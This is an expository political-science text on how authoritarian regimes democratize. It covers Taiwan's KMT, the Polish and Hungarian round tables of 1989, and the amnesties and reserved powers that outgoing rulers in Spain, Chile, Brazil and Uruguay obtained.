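Chiang died in January 1988, and Vice President Lee Teng-hui succeeded him. Lee was born in Taiwan, like most of the island's people, but many of the party's senior leaders had come from the mainland. Some of these mainlanders tried to delay his appointment as acting party chairman but failed.

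They tried again when his term ran out in 1990. Lee chose Lee Yuan-tsu, an official without a following of his own, as his running mate. His rivals, among them Premier Lee Huan and the defence minister, General Hau Pei-tsun, wanted the party's central committee to decide by secret ballot. Lee's side insisted that members vote by standing up, and won by 99 to 70 in the usual account. The procedure mattered because of Przeworski's tipping problem, since a member who has to stand in front of the chairman needs to be much surer of his colleagues before he defects than one who votes in secret. The rivals then sought votes in the National Assembly for a different ticket, but its candidates withdrew in early March.

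The assembly's elderly members now voted for larger allowances and longer terms. On 16 March students began a sit-in at the Chiang Kai-shek memorial in Taipei, and the protest grew to about 22,000 people. The protesters wanted a new National Assembly, an end to the emergency rules of 1948 that had suspended parts of the constitution, a national conference on reform, and a timetable for reform. On 21 March the assembly re-elected Lee, who was unopposed, with 641 votes. That evening he met the students' representatives and promised a conference, and the students went home the next day.

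The student protest gave Lee a reason to take reform outside the party. It did not save his presidency, because his rivals had given up more than a week before it peaked. The National Affairs Conference met from 28 June to 4 July 1990 with some 140 members, including DPP politicians, academics and former political prisoners. It had no legal authority and left many questions open, but participants broadly agreed that the old members of parliament should retire and that the people should choose the president in some form. Lee could then present these demands to his own party as a national consensus.

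Lee Teng-hui also divided his rivals. In May 1990 he made Hau premier in place of Lee Huan, which set the two conservative leaders against each other and required Hau to give up his military status. The DPP attacked the choice of a general, but it benefited from what followed. A constitutional court ruling made the legislature's old members leave by the end of 1991, and in December 1992 Taiwan elected its whole legislature for the first time. Early in 1993 DPP members and Lee Teng-hui's supporters in the KMT pressed Hau to resign, and he did. Some conservatives left the KMT that August to form the New Party.

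Direct election of the president was the last step, and it split the KMT. In 1992 a party committee proposed that an elected assembly should continue to choose the president, but follow the voters' instructions. Lee supported a direct vote, as the DPP did. The party postponed the decision, and a constitutional amendment introduced direct election in 1994. On 23 March 1996, after China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, Lee won 54% of the vote and Peng Ming-min of the DPP came second with 21%. DPP candidates for the National Assembly won about 30% on the same day, so many opposition supporters probably voted for Lee.

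Lee lacked a secure majority inside the regime and found allies outside it, as Geisel had in Brazil. This closely matches what O'Donnell and Schmitter expected softliners to do. Unlike Geisel, Lee was popular enough to win the resulting direct election.

### Conceding to thrive

In *Conceding and Thriving*, Slater and Wong (2012) build a general theory on cases like these, starting from Geddes's remark that party cadres simply want to hold office. An army leaves government when it democratizes, but a ruling party can win the free elections it concedes and stay in office. A party that expects to win therefore gives up much less.

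They think a party concedes on these terms when three conditions meet. It must have strengths that will last into democracy, above all a capable state and a record of economic growth that voters remember. It must receive a clear signal that its power has passed its peak. And its leaders must decide that reform is the better way to keep power. The signal can come from:

- an election in which the party does worse than it is used to, which is especially clear because votes record preferences directly
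- an economic crisis, which is less clear because a party can blame the world economy
- protest, especially when it brings several classes together and questions the party's right to rule
- a foreign patron who threatens to withdraw support

A ruling party at its peak sees no need for reform, and one whose support is collapsing expects to lose any fair election. Slater and Wong call the stage in between the "bittersweet spot".

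In an example with numbers invented for illustration, a party values governing a dictatorship at 5, governing a democracy at 4 and losing power at 0. If *s* is its chance of keeping power without reform and *q* is its chance of winning free elections, it concedes free elections when 4*q* is greater than 5*s*.

| | *s* | *q* | Refusing (5*s*) | Conceding (4*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its peak | 0.95 | 0.9 | 4.75 | 3.6 |
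| Just past its peak | 0.65 | 0.9 | 3.25 | 3.6 |
| In free fall | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The party concedes only in the middle row. If *s* and *q* were always equal and fell together, 5*s* would stay larger and the party would never concede. The theory therefore assumes that the regime's grip weakens before its popularity does.

*From Development to Democracy* (2022) applies the argument to twelve Asian countries and distinguishes a ruling party's confidence that it will win from its confidence that the country will stay stable. In a review, Croissant (2023) counts six of the twelve as having experimented with democracy. Singapore, China and Vietnam are "candidate" cases that could still concede, while Malaysia, Hong Kong and Cambodia are "embittered" cases that missed the chance to do so. Croissant admires the book but asks how anyone knows that Singapore's ruling party lacks confidence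 in stability. This is a serious problem, because if researchers infer confidence from whether a party conceded, no case can contradict the theory.

### How well the theory fits

Taiwan fits it closely. The KMT's share of the legislative vote fell from about 60% in 1989 to 53% in 1992 and 46% in 1995, slowly enough that the party stayed in government until 2000. It lost the presidency that year when two candidates from its own side split its vote, much as the two Kims had split the opposition's vote in South Korea. Hanelt (2023), another reviewer of the book, calls Taiwan easily its most clear-cut case.

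South Korea's concession is harder to explain. Slater and Wong wrote that a party is most likely to concede when it still expects a supermajority, but Roh won little more than a third of the vote. CIA files obtained by the South China Morning Post report that his camp had prepared to fix the election, with ballot tampering among the methods. Roh's closest aide, Park Chul-un, called the reports groundless. If they are right, the ruling party was guarding against defeat.

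The party's confidence of winning also does not easily explain the timing. In April 1987 the party already had a booming economy, an American patron who wanted reform and the warning of the 1985 election, yet Chun refused to concede. Eleven weeks later the party conceded, and the main change was the protest. Using the numbers above, suppose the rulers put *q* at 0.6 because they expected both Kims to run. With *s* at 0.9 in April, refusing is worth 4.5 and conceding 2.4. If the crowds and doubts about the army then cut *s* to 0.4, refusing is worth 2.0, less than the 2.4 from conceding, so the party concedes even though it is no more confident of winning than before.

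Slater and Wong can answer that South Korea's rulers still had a choice. According to Hanelt's summary of their book, the rulers could have cracked down as they had in the past, and by conceding they split the opposition and widened their own base. O'Brien (2016), in *Unbuilding from the Inside*, also judges Roh's position relatively secure, since the repressive apparatus could have kept the regime in power for a time. But that apparatus included the commanders who were telling Chun to keep the troops in barracks. The protests probably forced some concession, and the prospect of a divided opposition made free elections acceptable to the rulers.

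### The case for opposition pressure

Writers who credit the opposition can accept most of these facts. Slater and Wong treat protest as a signal to rulers, while these writers think it left rulers little choice. The two accounts differ over what would have happened if the rulers had ignored the protests. In South Korea, Chun would have needed the army to suppress them, and it might not have obeyed. In Taiwan, the KMT faced 22,000 students in one square and could have waited for them to leave.

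Even so, Taiwan's opposition did more than send signals. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, lists the pressures on the KMT as including the end of the Cold War and demands from civil society and a growing Taiwanese-nationalist movement. The DPP's founders formed their party before it was legal, which left Chiang to choose between arresting them and tolerating them. The DPP also wanted a direct presidential election when the KMT's own committee was proposing something less. The KMT's strength explains why it could risk accepting these demands, but it would probably not have raised them itself.

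Slater and Wong suggest that their cases may contradict O'Donnell and Schmitter's claim that every transition begins with divisions inside the regime. Taiwan partly supports Slater and Wong. In 1986 nobody in the KMT could challenge Chiang, and he began the opening without a visible split. He also doesn't fit easily with O'Donnell and Schmitter's finding that no personal dictator had ever started a transition, although he ruled through a party that outlived him. The split came after his death, in the struggle over his succession, and the choice of president passed to the voters during that struggle. Chiang could have stopped at a legal opposition and an unelected president. Lee had good reason to go further, because his rivals had sought the votes to replace him in the old National Assembly.

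## How did the Polish and Hungarian round tables end communist rule?

Like the ruling parties of South Korea and Taiwan, the communist parties of Poland and Hungary expected to stay in power when they made concessions to their opponents, but both lost it after the round tables of 1989. Poland's party reserved 65% of the seats in the lower house for itself and its allies, yet lost control of the government less than three months after the vote. Hungary's party reserved no seats and came fourth in the election.

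### Why Poland's generals wanted to talk

General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led Poland's Communist Party, had imposed martial law in December 1981 to crush Solidarity, a trade union with some ten million members. By 1988 he was the party's most powerful softliner. For *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland*, Hayden interviewed him and most of the party's other negotiators and read Politburo papers from the time. Nearly all of the negotiators told her that they opened talks because their economic reforms had failed. Further reform meant higher prices, which Poles would not accept from the party alone. The government had lost a 1987 referendum on its reforms because it counted the yes votes as a share of all eligible voters.

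Strikes broke out in the spring of 1988 and again in August. The party's negotiators described them to Hayden as weak. According to General Czesław Kiszczak, the interior minister, only about 300 of the thousands of workers at Gdańsk joined in August. But the website Polish History compares the strikes to a gun pointed at the authorities' heads, and New Eastern Europe's *The Polish Round Table* reports that the authorities feared a larger wave. The former officials had a reason to play down the strikes, because weak strikes make the talks look like the officials' own free choice. Even a small strike could be costly. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that some workers who threatened to strike in the morning had a 50% pay rise by the end of their shift.

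The strikers' age worried both sides, because many were too young to have taken part in Solidarity in 1980 and did not defer to its leader, Lech Wałęsa. Jerzy Wiatr, a sociologist who negotiated for the party, thought that Wałęsa's circle would probably have lost control of the union by refusing to talk. In Przeworski's extrication game, a deal becomes possible when moderates fear radicals more than they fear softliners, and Solidarity's leaders seem to have been close to that position. Kiszczak went on television on 26 August to offer round-table talks and met Wałęsa five days later.

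### The threat to resign

Most of the party had not agreed to legalize Solidarity. Three weeks after Kiszczak and Wałęsa met, Jaruzelski had a paper sent to senior officials explaining why restoring the union was "not possible". Mieczysław Rakowski, who became prime minister that autumn, offered cabinet posts to the opposition instead. Its leaders refused because their followers would have seen them as part of the system.

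Then the head of the official unions, Alfred Miodowicz, challenged Wałęsa to a television debate. About 20 million people watched it on 30 November. In a poll afterwards, 64% thought Wałęsa had won and 1% thought Miodowicz had. Jaruzelski later complained to the official unions that the debate had taken the party leadership by surprise.

Jaruzelski removed opponents before he forced a decision. Encyklopedia Solidarności records that six conservatives left the Politburo in December 1988, and that two supporters of talks, Stanisław Ciosek and Janusz Reykowski, were among the new members. When the Central Committee met again in January 1989, its members argued for 17 hours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Warsaw Tries to Define New Role for Solidarity*, Jaruzelski, Rakowski, Kiszczak and the defence minister, Florian Siwicki, all offered to resign. The committee then endorsed a position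 that opened the way to legalizing Solidarity, although the historian Paczkowski writes that a quarter of its members opposed legalization.

Kiszczak told Hayden that the three generals had planned the threat to resign as a "trick" and that Rakowski joined in when he heard of it. It worked because members who voted to keep Solidarity illegal would also have lost the heads of the party, government, army and police on the same day, and they had no replacements ready. Torcuato Fernández-Miranda had made rejection similarly risky in Spain by putting the whole reform to a single vote.

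### The bargain

The two sides nearly failed to agree on whose concessions should come first. On 27 January, at a government villa in Magdalenka, the party's negotiators asked Solidarity to renounce strikes and accept the elections before it was legalized. Solidarity's negotiators replied that they could not restrain strikers without a legal organization. They settled on a government promise to change the trade union law once the terms of a wider agreement were ready.

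The Round Table opened on 6 February and ended on 5 April. The main terms were:

- Solidarity became legal again.
- In the Sejm, the lower house, the party and its allies kept 299 of the 460 seats (65%), and candidates from outside the coalition competed for the other 161 (35%).
- Voters chose all 100 members of a new Senate freely.
- The two houses together elected a president with strong powers, and both sides understood that this would be Jaruzelski.

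In September 1988 the party's planners had proposed a much safer arrangement, with no direct elections to the Senate and a president who would always be a party member. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a young minister, suggested the freely elected Senate at Magdalenka in early March without consulting most of his colleagues. The government spokesman told foreign journalists about it before the Politburo could discuss it. When Reykowski telephoned Wiatr with the news, Wiatr told him it would be a disaster.

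The negotiators fought hardest over the majority the Sejm would need to overrule the Senate when it rejected a law. The party wanted three-fifths. Solidarity insisted on two-thirds, or 307 seats, which was eight more than the coalition had, a gap of about 2% of the Sejm. Ciosek accepted this because he expected to keep all 299 coalition votes and gain a few from deputies on the other side.

### Rules that magnified a defeat

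Solidarity won about 70% of the votes in June and the government side about 25%. This gave Solidarity all 161 open seats in the Sejm and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. Kaminski (1999) argues in *How Communism Could Have Been Saved* that the party agreed to the elections because it overestimated its support, and that another voting system, the single transferable vote, would have been acceptable to both sides and far better for the communists.

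The Senate election rules allowed Solidarity to win all of a province's seats with only a majority of the vote. Most provinces elected two senators, and voters there could support two candidates. A candidate needed more than half the votes to win in the first round, and Solidarity ran one candidate for each seat. If every province had voted 70% for Solidarity, 25% for the government side and 5% for others, both Solidarity candidates in each two-seat province would have received 70% and won.

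Under the single transferable vote, people rank the candidates, and votes that a winner does not need pass to the next choice. In a district with four seats, a candidate is sure to win with just over a fifth of the votes, so Solidarity's 70% is enough for three seats and the government's 25% is enough for one. In a district with two seats, that threshold rises to just over a third, so the government wins none.

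The constitutional lawyer Stanisław Gebethner, who advised the government side, proposed 13 large constituencies of about eight seats each, with seats allocated by the d'Hondt method. This method divides each list's vote by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the seats to the highest results. If Solidarity won 70 percent of the vote in an eight-seat constituency and the government won 25 percent, the eight highest results would be Solidarity's 70, 35, 23.3, 17.5, 14 and 11.7 and the government's 25 and 12.5, so Solidarity would get six seats and the government two.

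| Rule | Seats per district | Solidarity | Government side | Government senators out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with a second round (the rule in 1989) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Single transferable vote | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Single transferable vote | 4 | 3 | 1 | about 25 |
| d'Hondt | 8 | 6 | 2 | about 25 |

District size therefore mattered as well as the formula. Hayden reports that Kaminski had districts of three or four seats in mind. Wiatr suggested the smaller change of keeping two-seat provinces but giving each person one vote. This might not have helped, because Solidarity could have won both seats by dividing its 70% of the vote evenly between two candidates.

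### Why the party chose them

The party's leaders thought they would win most of the 30 or so rural provinces. If they had been right, the majority rule would have given them about 60 senators, probably more than a proportional rule would have. Andrzej Werblan, a former Politburo member, says that party headquarters expected 64. Hayden treats the choice of rule and the estimate of support as separate mistakes, but the party chose the rule largely because it overestimated its support.

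The estimate relied on polls of confidence in the party. Kaminski found that about 30% of people refused to answer such polls in the late 1980s, and many of them supported Solidarity. Others did not believe their answers were secret. Even so, in a January 1989 poll only 26% thought the party served society well. Rakowski recalled that the polls in May showed the government side at 14% and Solidarity at 40%, and that the leaders had assumed the undecided would vote for them.

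Party leaders also misjudged their support in the countryside. Under the old system, officials had for years let one person vote for a whole family, which raised turnout, and party leaders mistook high turnout for loyalty. They expected the Catholic Church to stay neutral, but parish priests helped Solidarity campaign. Solidarity's relative support was strongest in poor rural areas.

Gebethner, Werblan and Wiatr warned the leadership about the majority rule. Gebethner says Józef Czyrek, a Politburo member, found his plan academically interesting but preferred to trust the provincial secretaries' instincts.

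The party then weakened its position by running too many candidates. Nearly 700 of its members competed for 156 of its own Sejm seats, and in one Senate contest 17 of them split its vote. Another 35 Sejm seats were reserved for a national list of prominent figures, who ran unopposed but needed half the votes. Voters marked their ballots by crossing out names, and Solidarity's activists showed them how to cross out nearly everyone. Only two of the 35 were elected, and Rakowski was among those who lost.

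### The satellites change sides

For forty years two small parties, the United Peasant Party and the Democratic Party, had voted with the communists. The 65% share included their seats, so the communists had no majority of their own:

| Group in the Sejm | Seats |
|---|---|
| Communist Party | 173 |
| United Peasant Party | 76 |
| Democratic Party | 27 |
| Catholic groups allied with the government | 23 |
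| Solidarity | 161 |

Trouble first appeared on 19 July, when the two houses elected Jaruzelski president by a single vote. He would have lost if some Solidarity members had not helped him by staying away or spoiling their ballots. The Center for History and New Media's *Solidarity Comes to Power* reports that opposition leaders feared hardliners would react if they shut the party out completely.

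Jaruzelski chose Kiszczak as prime minister, but Kiszczak could not form a government. Wałęsa then offered a coalition to the two small parties, which together with Solidarity had 264 seats, more than the 231 needed for a majority. Jaruzelski accepted the coalition in mid-August. The Los Angeles Times' *Walesa to Form East Bloc's 1st Non-Communist Regime* reported that Wałęsa offered the communists the defence and interior ministries, which could ease Soviet fears. On 24 August the Sejm elected Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic editor and Solidarity adviser, as prime minister.

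The seat arithmetic supports Kaminski's argument that better election rules could have saved the party, but only just. If the government side had won a quarter of the open Sejm seats through friendly independents, Solidarity would have had about 121 seats. With the two small parties it would then have had 224, seven short of a majority, and a few Catholic deputies could have supplied the missing votes. About 25 friendly senators would also have given Jaruzelski a comfortable victory. The stronger point in Kaminski's favour is that the small parties might not have deserted after a milder defeat.

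Hayden uses the Polish case to compare Przeworski's view that transitions result from rulers' mistakes with Colomer's view that some rulers knowingly accept them. She mostly sides with Przeworski, and she has evidence of the kind of mistake his liberalization game requires, although the Polish leaders misjudged how people would vote rather than whether repression would work. In February 1989 Jaruzelski told Czechoslovakia's communist leader that the aim was to "neutralize" Solidarity during a difficult year or two. He had reason to say this to a hardliner, but Kwaśniewski, who proposed the free Senate and has no motive to make himself look naive, also said that there would have been no such election if the party had foreseen the result. Colomer may be right about some younger officials, who were already thinking about a new left-wing party, but they did not make the main decisions.

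### Hungary's reformers break ranks

Hungary's party divided more openly. In May 1988 it replaced János Kádár, its leader since 1956, with Károly Grósz, who wanted economic reform under firm party control. Imre Pozsgay, another member of the leadership, wanted reform to go much further. In January 1989, while Grósz was abroad, Pozsgay said on the radio that the 1956 revolt was a popular uprising. The party had always called it a counter-revolution, and Kádár owed his power to the Soviet troops who crushed it. Conservatives were furious, but in February the Central Committee left Pozsgay in his post and accepted the principle of a multiparty system.

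Hungary had no equivalent of Solidarity. Its opposition consisted of small new groups, chiefly the nationalist Hungarian Democratic Forum, the liberal Alliance of Free Democrats, and Fidesz, a party for young people. They feared the ruling party would negotiate with each of them separately and play them off against one another. On 22 March they formed the Opposition Round Table and agreed to settle their disagreements in private and negotiate as one side. They turned down an invitation to talks in April because it did not recognize them as one side.

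The Hungarian party wanted the official unions and similar bodies in the talks too. In June the party and the opposition agreed to three-sided talks, with these bodies as the third side. By most accounts, they had little influence. The talks opened on 13 June, nine days after the vote in Poland.

Three days later about 200,000 people attended the reburial of Imre Nagy, the prime minister of 1956, whom Kádár's government had hanged in 1958. Pozsgay and Miklós Németh, the prime minister at the time, stood guard beside the coffins. The ceremony let the softliners publicly separate themselves from the hardliners on the question that most damaged the party's claim to rule. Within ten days the Central Committee had made Grósz share the leadership with three reformers.

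### Why a weaker opposition got freer elections

Hungary's communists agreed to elections with no reserved seats, although the opposition there was much weaker than Poland's. Bruszt and Stark warn in *Remaking the Political Field in Hungary* that the drama of 1989 led observers to overestimate the strength of organized democratic forces. If they are right, the talks depended more on how strong each side believed the other to be than on their actual strength.

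Poland's communists remembered Solidarity's ten million members, so they asked for a guaranteed majority. Hungary's reformers faced groups that few voters had heard of, and Pozsgay was one of the country's most popular politicians. The reformers thought they could win a free election, or at least lead a coalition after one, so they saw no need for a guarantee. They had also just seen Poland's communists humiliated despite their guarantees. The reformers' thinking fits Slater and Wong's theory that ruling parties concede because they expect to win, but they were wrong about their chances. Opposition candidates won several by-elections that summer.

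The opposition feared that the party was still strong enough to divide it, so its members united before negotiating. They disagreed about how strong Pozsgay was and how much he mattered. The party's reformers wanted voters to elect a president before the parliamentary elections, when Pozsgay would be the best-known candidate. The Democratic Forum accepted this in the agreement of 18 September. The Free Democrats and Fidesz refused to sign but did not block it.

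The Free Democrats instead collected signatures for a referendum. On 26 November voters decided by 50.07% to 49.93%, a margin of about 6,000 votes, that the new parliament should be elected first. Parliament would then choose the president, so Pozsgay lost his best chance of winning the office.

The early presidential election was the closest thing the softliners had to a guarantee. In Przeworski's extrication game, softliners who lose their guarantees go back to the hardliners. Hungary's softliners could not, because in October they had dissolved the old party and founded a Socialist Party in its place. The Socialists won about 11% of the vote in the spring of 1990. Szelenyi and Szelenyi's *The Vacuum in Hungarian Politics* describes the winners as Christian-nationalist centre-right parties.

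### The Soviet factor

Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956 and the Czechoslovak reforms in 1968. Moscow claimed the right to intervene wherever communist rule was in danger, a policy Western writers called the Brezhnev Doctrine. Mikhail Gorbachev gradually abandoned this claim. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its system, and announced troop withdrawals from Eastern Europe. By the usual account, he told Hungary's leaders in March 1989 that he would not repeat the 1956 intervention.

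Because of Gorbachev's restraint, Polish and Hungarian hardliners could no longer expect Soviet troops to rescue them if their own forces failed. This lowered their estimate *r* of the chance that repression would work. It also meant that softliners could make concessions without provoking an invasion. Repression was still possible, however, since Jaruzelski still commanded the Polish forces that had carried out martial law in 1981.

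Nobody at the Polish talks could be sure how far Gorbachev would go. Kennedy writes in *Negotiating Revolution in Poland* that important participants admitted they did not know how neighbouring governments would react. Jaruzelski told Hayden that he went to Moscow in late April and reassured Gorbachev by pointing to the 65% share and his own expected presidency. The uncertainty helps explain why Solidarity accepted a minority of the Sejm. Kennedy also describes critics who say that a more patient opposition would not have needed to compromise. That is easier to say now than in April 1989, when hardliners still had the means to use violence.

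Poland and Hungary are a weak test of any theory that explains transitions by domestic splits alone, because Moscow's role was so important. Both countries' communist parties had been divided before. Nagy led a reforming faction in Hungary in 1956, as Dubček did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Soviet tanks ended both openings. Once Moscow tolerated change, the governments of East Germany and Czechoslovakia fell within weeks in the autumn of 1989, although neither had a reforming faction in charge when the protests began. Domestic splits better explain why Poland and Hungary went first and why they negotiated their transitions. Even their negotiated terms soon gave way, and McFaul argues that in such cases the winners created the democracy, not the pact.

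The Polish round table also influenced the Hungarian one, whose negotiators knew the Polish result before their own talks began. Kennedy traces how the round table then spread to Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Bulgaria. A defender of O'Donnell and Schmitter could reply that the decisive split was in Moscow, between Gorbachev and the Soviet hardliners, and that the whole bloc was in effect one regime. This defense is reasonable, but it treats the revolutions of 1989 as a single case.

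## What do outgoing rulers get for leaving?

Rulers who give up power risk prison, exile and the loss of their property, so they ask for protection before they go. Poland's communists asked for a majority of seats and the presidency, and Portugal's officers asked for a council with a say over legislation. It is harder to say whether such promises last once the people who demanded them have left office.

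### What is traded

Most of the protections that rulers have obtained fall under a few headings:

- **Amnesty or immunity.** An amnesty bars prosecution for past crimes, while immunity protects people because of a post they hold.
- **Safe exile.** Ferdinand Marcos left the Philippines for Hawaii in 1986 on an American aircraft.
- **Appointed seats.** Chile's 1980 constitution put former commanders in the Senate without an election.
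- **Military privileges.** These include separate courts, a guaranteed budget and control over promotions.
- **Vetoes.** The party that had run apartheid in South Africa got places in the first democratic cabinet, which was supposed to decide by consensus. Another clause protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement for some years.
- **Electoral rules.** The old elite can choose a voting system that turns a minority of votes into many seats.

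Reserved powers are offices, budgets or policy areas that elected governments cannot control. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, add less obvious devices to the list, such as bans on retroactive punishment. They also include the large majorities needed to amend a constitution, which protect all the other devices.

### The commitment problem

Softliners in Przeworski's extrication game go back to the hardliners because nothing stops the moderates from dropping their guarantees later. Sutter (1995) argues in *Settling Old Scores* that this commitment problem can prevent a peaceful transition that both sides want, because no court will enforce a political deal.

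Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Sutter's, that a ruler values staying in power at 3, leaving safely at 4 and leaving to face trial at 0. The opposition values his staying at 0, democracy without a trial at 4 and democracy with a trial at 5. Both sides prefer a safe exit to dictatorship, but the opposition would prefer to put the ruler on trial once he left. He expects this and stays, so he gets 3 and the opposition gets 0.

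One solution is for the army to remain a threat to the new government. Sutter wrote that the possibility of military re-intervention makes the other side comply. Let *c* be the chance that a trial provokes a coup, which would put the opposition back at 0. A trial is then worth 5(1 − *c*) to the opposition, which is less than the 4 it gets by keeping its word if *c* is above 20%. The ruler can leave safely as long as the new government believes the risk is that high. If *c* falls to 10% after some years, a trial is worth 4.5, and the opposition does better by breaking its promise.

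Asylum is another partial remedy in Sutter's account, since it puts the ruler out of his successors' reach. But he must rely on a foreign government, which may later withdraw its protection. Nigeria gave the Liberian president Charles Taylor refuge in 2003 and handed him over for trial in 2006.

Democracy may also bring in parties that took no part in the bargain and have even less reason to keep it, as Albertus and Menaldo (2014) point out in *Dealing with Dictators*. They think a constitution helps because it can outlast the threat of a coup. To replace it, its opponents have to agree on an alternative and assemble a large majority. If they ignore it, they weaken the other laws that protect them. Officers and property owners can also treat a clear breach as the signal to act together.

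### What was in the police files

In *Captured Commitments*, Nalepa (2010) asks why communists in Poland and Hungary allowed free elections in return for promises of amnesty, and why the election winners in many countries kept their word. Fear of a coup does not explain Poland or Hungary well, because the old rulers soon lost control of the forces that might have staged one.

Her answer is that the secret police had recruited informers inside the opposition movements, the "skeletons in its closet". The communists knew roughly how many informers there were, but the opposition's leaders did not. A new government that opened the files or barred former collaborators from office (lustration) might therefore harm its own members. The communists' readiness to negotiate could also be a sign that the opposition was heavily infiltrated, since rulers who knew this had less to fear from leaving.

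Poland had an early example of the danger. In June 1992 the interior minister gave parliament a list of politicians recorded as collaborators in the secret police files, including President Lech Wałęsa. The government fell that night, and Poland did not pass a lustration law until 1997. In 2016, after the death of Czesław Kiszczak, the communist-era interior minister who had negotiated with Wałęsa, investigators found at his home a file he had kept for decades. It recorded Wałęsa as a paid informer in the early 1970s, which Wałęsa denied.

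This kind of insurance loses value as politicians with nothing in the files replace those who might be named. Ang and Nalepa (2019), in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?*, argue that it also harms voters, because old elites can use the same secrets to extort policy concessions from collaborators who win office, and that lustration can stop them by making the secrets public. The explanation requires that the police had informers in the opposition and that the opposition was unsure who they were, so it fits communist Europe better than Latin America, where officers relied on their weapons.

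### Four amnesties

Spain's elected parliament passed an amnesty on 14 October 1977 by 296 votes to 2, with 18 abstentions. The left and the Basque and Catalan nationalists had campaigned for it because some of their own people were in prison. Two clauses also covered officials and police who had violated people's rights. Alianza Popular, the party of many former Francoists, abstained.

The amnesty law has been durable. Judge Baltasar Garzón opened an inquiry into the disappearances of the civil war and the dictatorship in 2008, and hardliners' groups had him prosecuted for it. In February 2012 the Supreme Court acquitted him but said that the amnesty barred such inquiries. The Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2021. A 2022 law on democratic memory required judges to interpret the amnesty in line with international law, and in 2023 a Madrid court heard a complaint of torture under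 the dictatorship for the first time. Even so, by the end of 2025 no Spanish court had convicted an official of the dictatorship for such crimes.

In 1978, twelve years before it left office, Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile decreed an amnesty for itself covering crimes committed between the coup of September 1973 and March 1978. The Supreme Court upheld the decree in 1990. Pinochet still commanded the army, and in May 1993 he put soldiers in combat dress around its headquarters while prosecutors investigated payments to his son.

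Pinochet gave up command of the army in March 1998. That September the Supreme Court ruled in one case that the Geneva Conventions could override the amnesty, and in October British police arrested him in London on a Spanish warrant. Chilean judges also reasoned that if a victim's body had not been found, the kidnapping had continued past March 1978, when the amnesty's coverage ended, so the amnesty did not apply. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in a 2004 conviction of Manuel Contreras, the former secret police chief. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2006 that the amnesty violated the American Convention. Congress never repealed it, but courts have since convicted several hundred former agents. Pinochet died in December 2006 with charges pending and no conviction.

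In 1979, João Figueiredo's government in Brazil passed an amnesty law for political crimes and crimes "connected" with them, which judges took to include torture by state agents. The law excluded opponents convicted of offences such as terrorism or kidnapping, so the exchange was less equal than its defenders later claimed.

In April 2010 Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the 1979 amnesty law by seven votes to two. Eros Grau, who wrote the leading opinion and had been imprisoned by the regime, treated the law as part of the political settlement that had made the transition possible. Seven months later the Inter-American Court ruled that the amnesty could not block investigations. Federal prosecutors have since brought dozens of cases, and Brazilian judges have stopped nearly all of them. In February 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether the amnesty covers crimes that continue, such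 as hiding a body. Chile's judges had used a similar argument.

The court has been much tougher on a recent plot. In September 2025 a panel convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro, by four votes to one, of leading an attempt to stay in power after losing the 2022 election, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. It also convicted three retired four-star generals and a former navy commander, among others. Bolsonaro began serving his sentence that November. Congress voted in December to shorten the plotters' sentences, but President Lula vetoed the bill in January 2026. No Brazilian court had previously punished generals for trying to overthrow a government. The convictions don't affect the 1979 amnesty, because they concern acts committed more than forty years later.

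Uruguay freed its political prisoners in 1985 under a law that did not protect the military. Officers then made clear they would not answer court summonses. Parliament passed an "expiry" law on 22 December 1986, just before the first of them were due to appear. The law ended the state's claim to punish the officers but let the president decide which cases it covered.

Uruguayan voters kept the law in a 1989 referendum, by roughly 57% to 43%. By then, one argument for keeping it was the danger of a military revolt. From 2005 a left-wing president, Tabaré Vázquez, used his discretion to let cases proceed, and the last military ruler, Gregorio Álvarez, received a 25-year sentence in October 2009. The Supreme Court found the law unconstitutional in a particular case the same month, but days later a proposal to annul it failed with about 48% of the vote. The Inter-American Court ruled against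 Uruguay in February 2011, and in October parliament restored the state's power to prosecute. Courts were still convicting former officers in the mid-2020s.

Sutter's logic fits Chile and Uruguay, where trials became common only after the army had stopped being a threat. It fits Spain poorly, because the amnesty still holds there even though nobody has seriously feared a coup since the 1980s. A likely reason is that the Spanish opposition wanted the law for itself and voted for it, so later leaders could not easily call it the dictators' work. Brazil is in between, because many opponents came home under a law that the generals wrote. The regional court's rulings alone cannot explain the difference, since it ruled against Brazil as well as Chile and Uruguay.

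### Chile's reserved powers

Chile's officers also kept a long list of privileges when Patricio Aylwin became president in March 1990. Each went at a different time:

| Protection | Ended | Years after March 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinochet's command of the army | 1998 | 8 |
| Appointed and lifetime senators | 2005 | 15 |
| Commanders whom the president could not freely dismiss | 2005 | 15 |
| Military trials of civilians | 2010 | 20 |
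| Two-seat ("binomial") electoral districts | 2015 | 25 |
| A tenth of the state copper company's export sales for arms | 2019 | 29 |
| Majorities of three-fifths or two-thirds to amend the constitution | 2022 | 32 |

The electoral system helped the old regime's supporters most. Each district elected two members, and a list won both seats only if it got twice the votes of the next list. If one list got 65% of the vote and the next got 33%, each won one seat.

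According to Albertus and Menaldo, the right agreed to give up the appointed senators because the arrangement was about to favour the centre-left. Three centre-left presidents in a row had held the power to appoint some of them, and former presidents were also entitled to seats. In return, the right got a weaker presidency and a stronger Constitutional Tribunal, which it hoped would defend the electoral system.

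A sudden shock can also lead elites to vote against their own constitutional protections. *Why Elites Sometimes Undo Their Own Constitutional Privileges* (Albertus, Menaldo and Rojas-Vallejos 2024) models this as a bandwagon. A radical minority proposes a reform, a shock makes it popular, and moderates join for fear of losing their seats. A president who dislikes the reform then does better to give up his veto in exchange for concessions. The paper's example is Chile's private pension system, a legacy of the dictatorship. During the pandemic, the centre-right president Sebastián Piñera let through three withdrawals from people's pension accounts, which together came to 19% of GDP by May 2021. The radicals had wanted to abolish the private funds altogether, but did not succeed.

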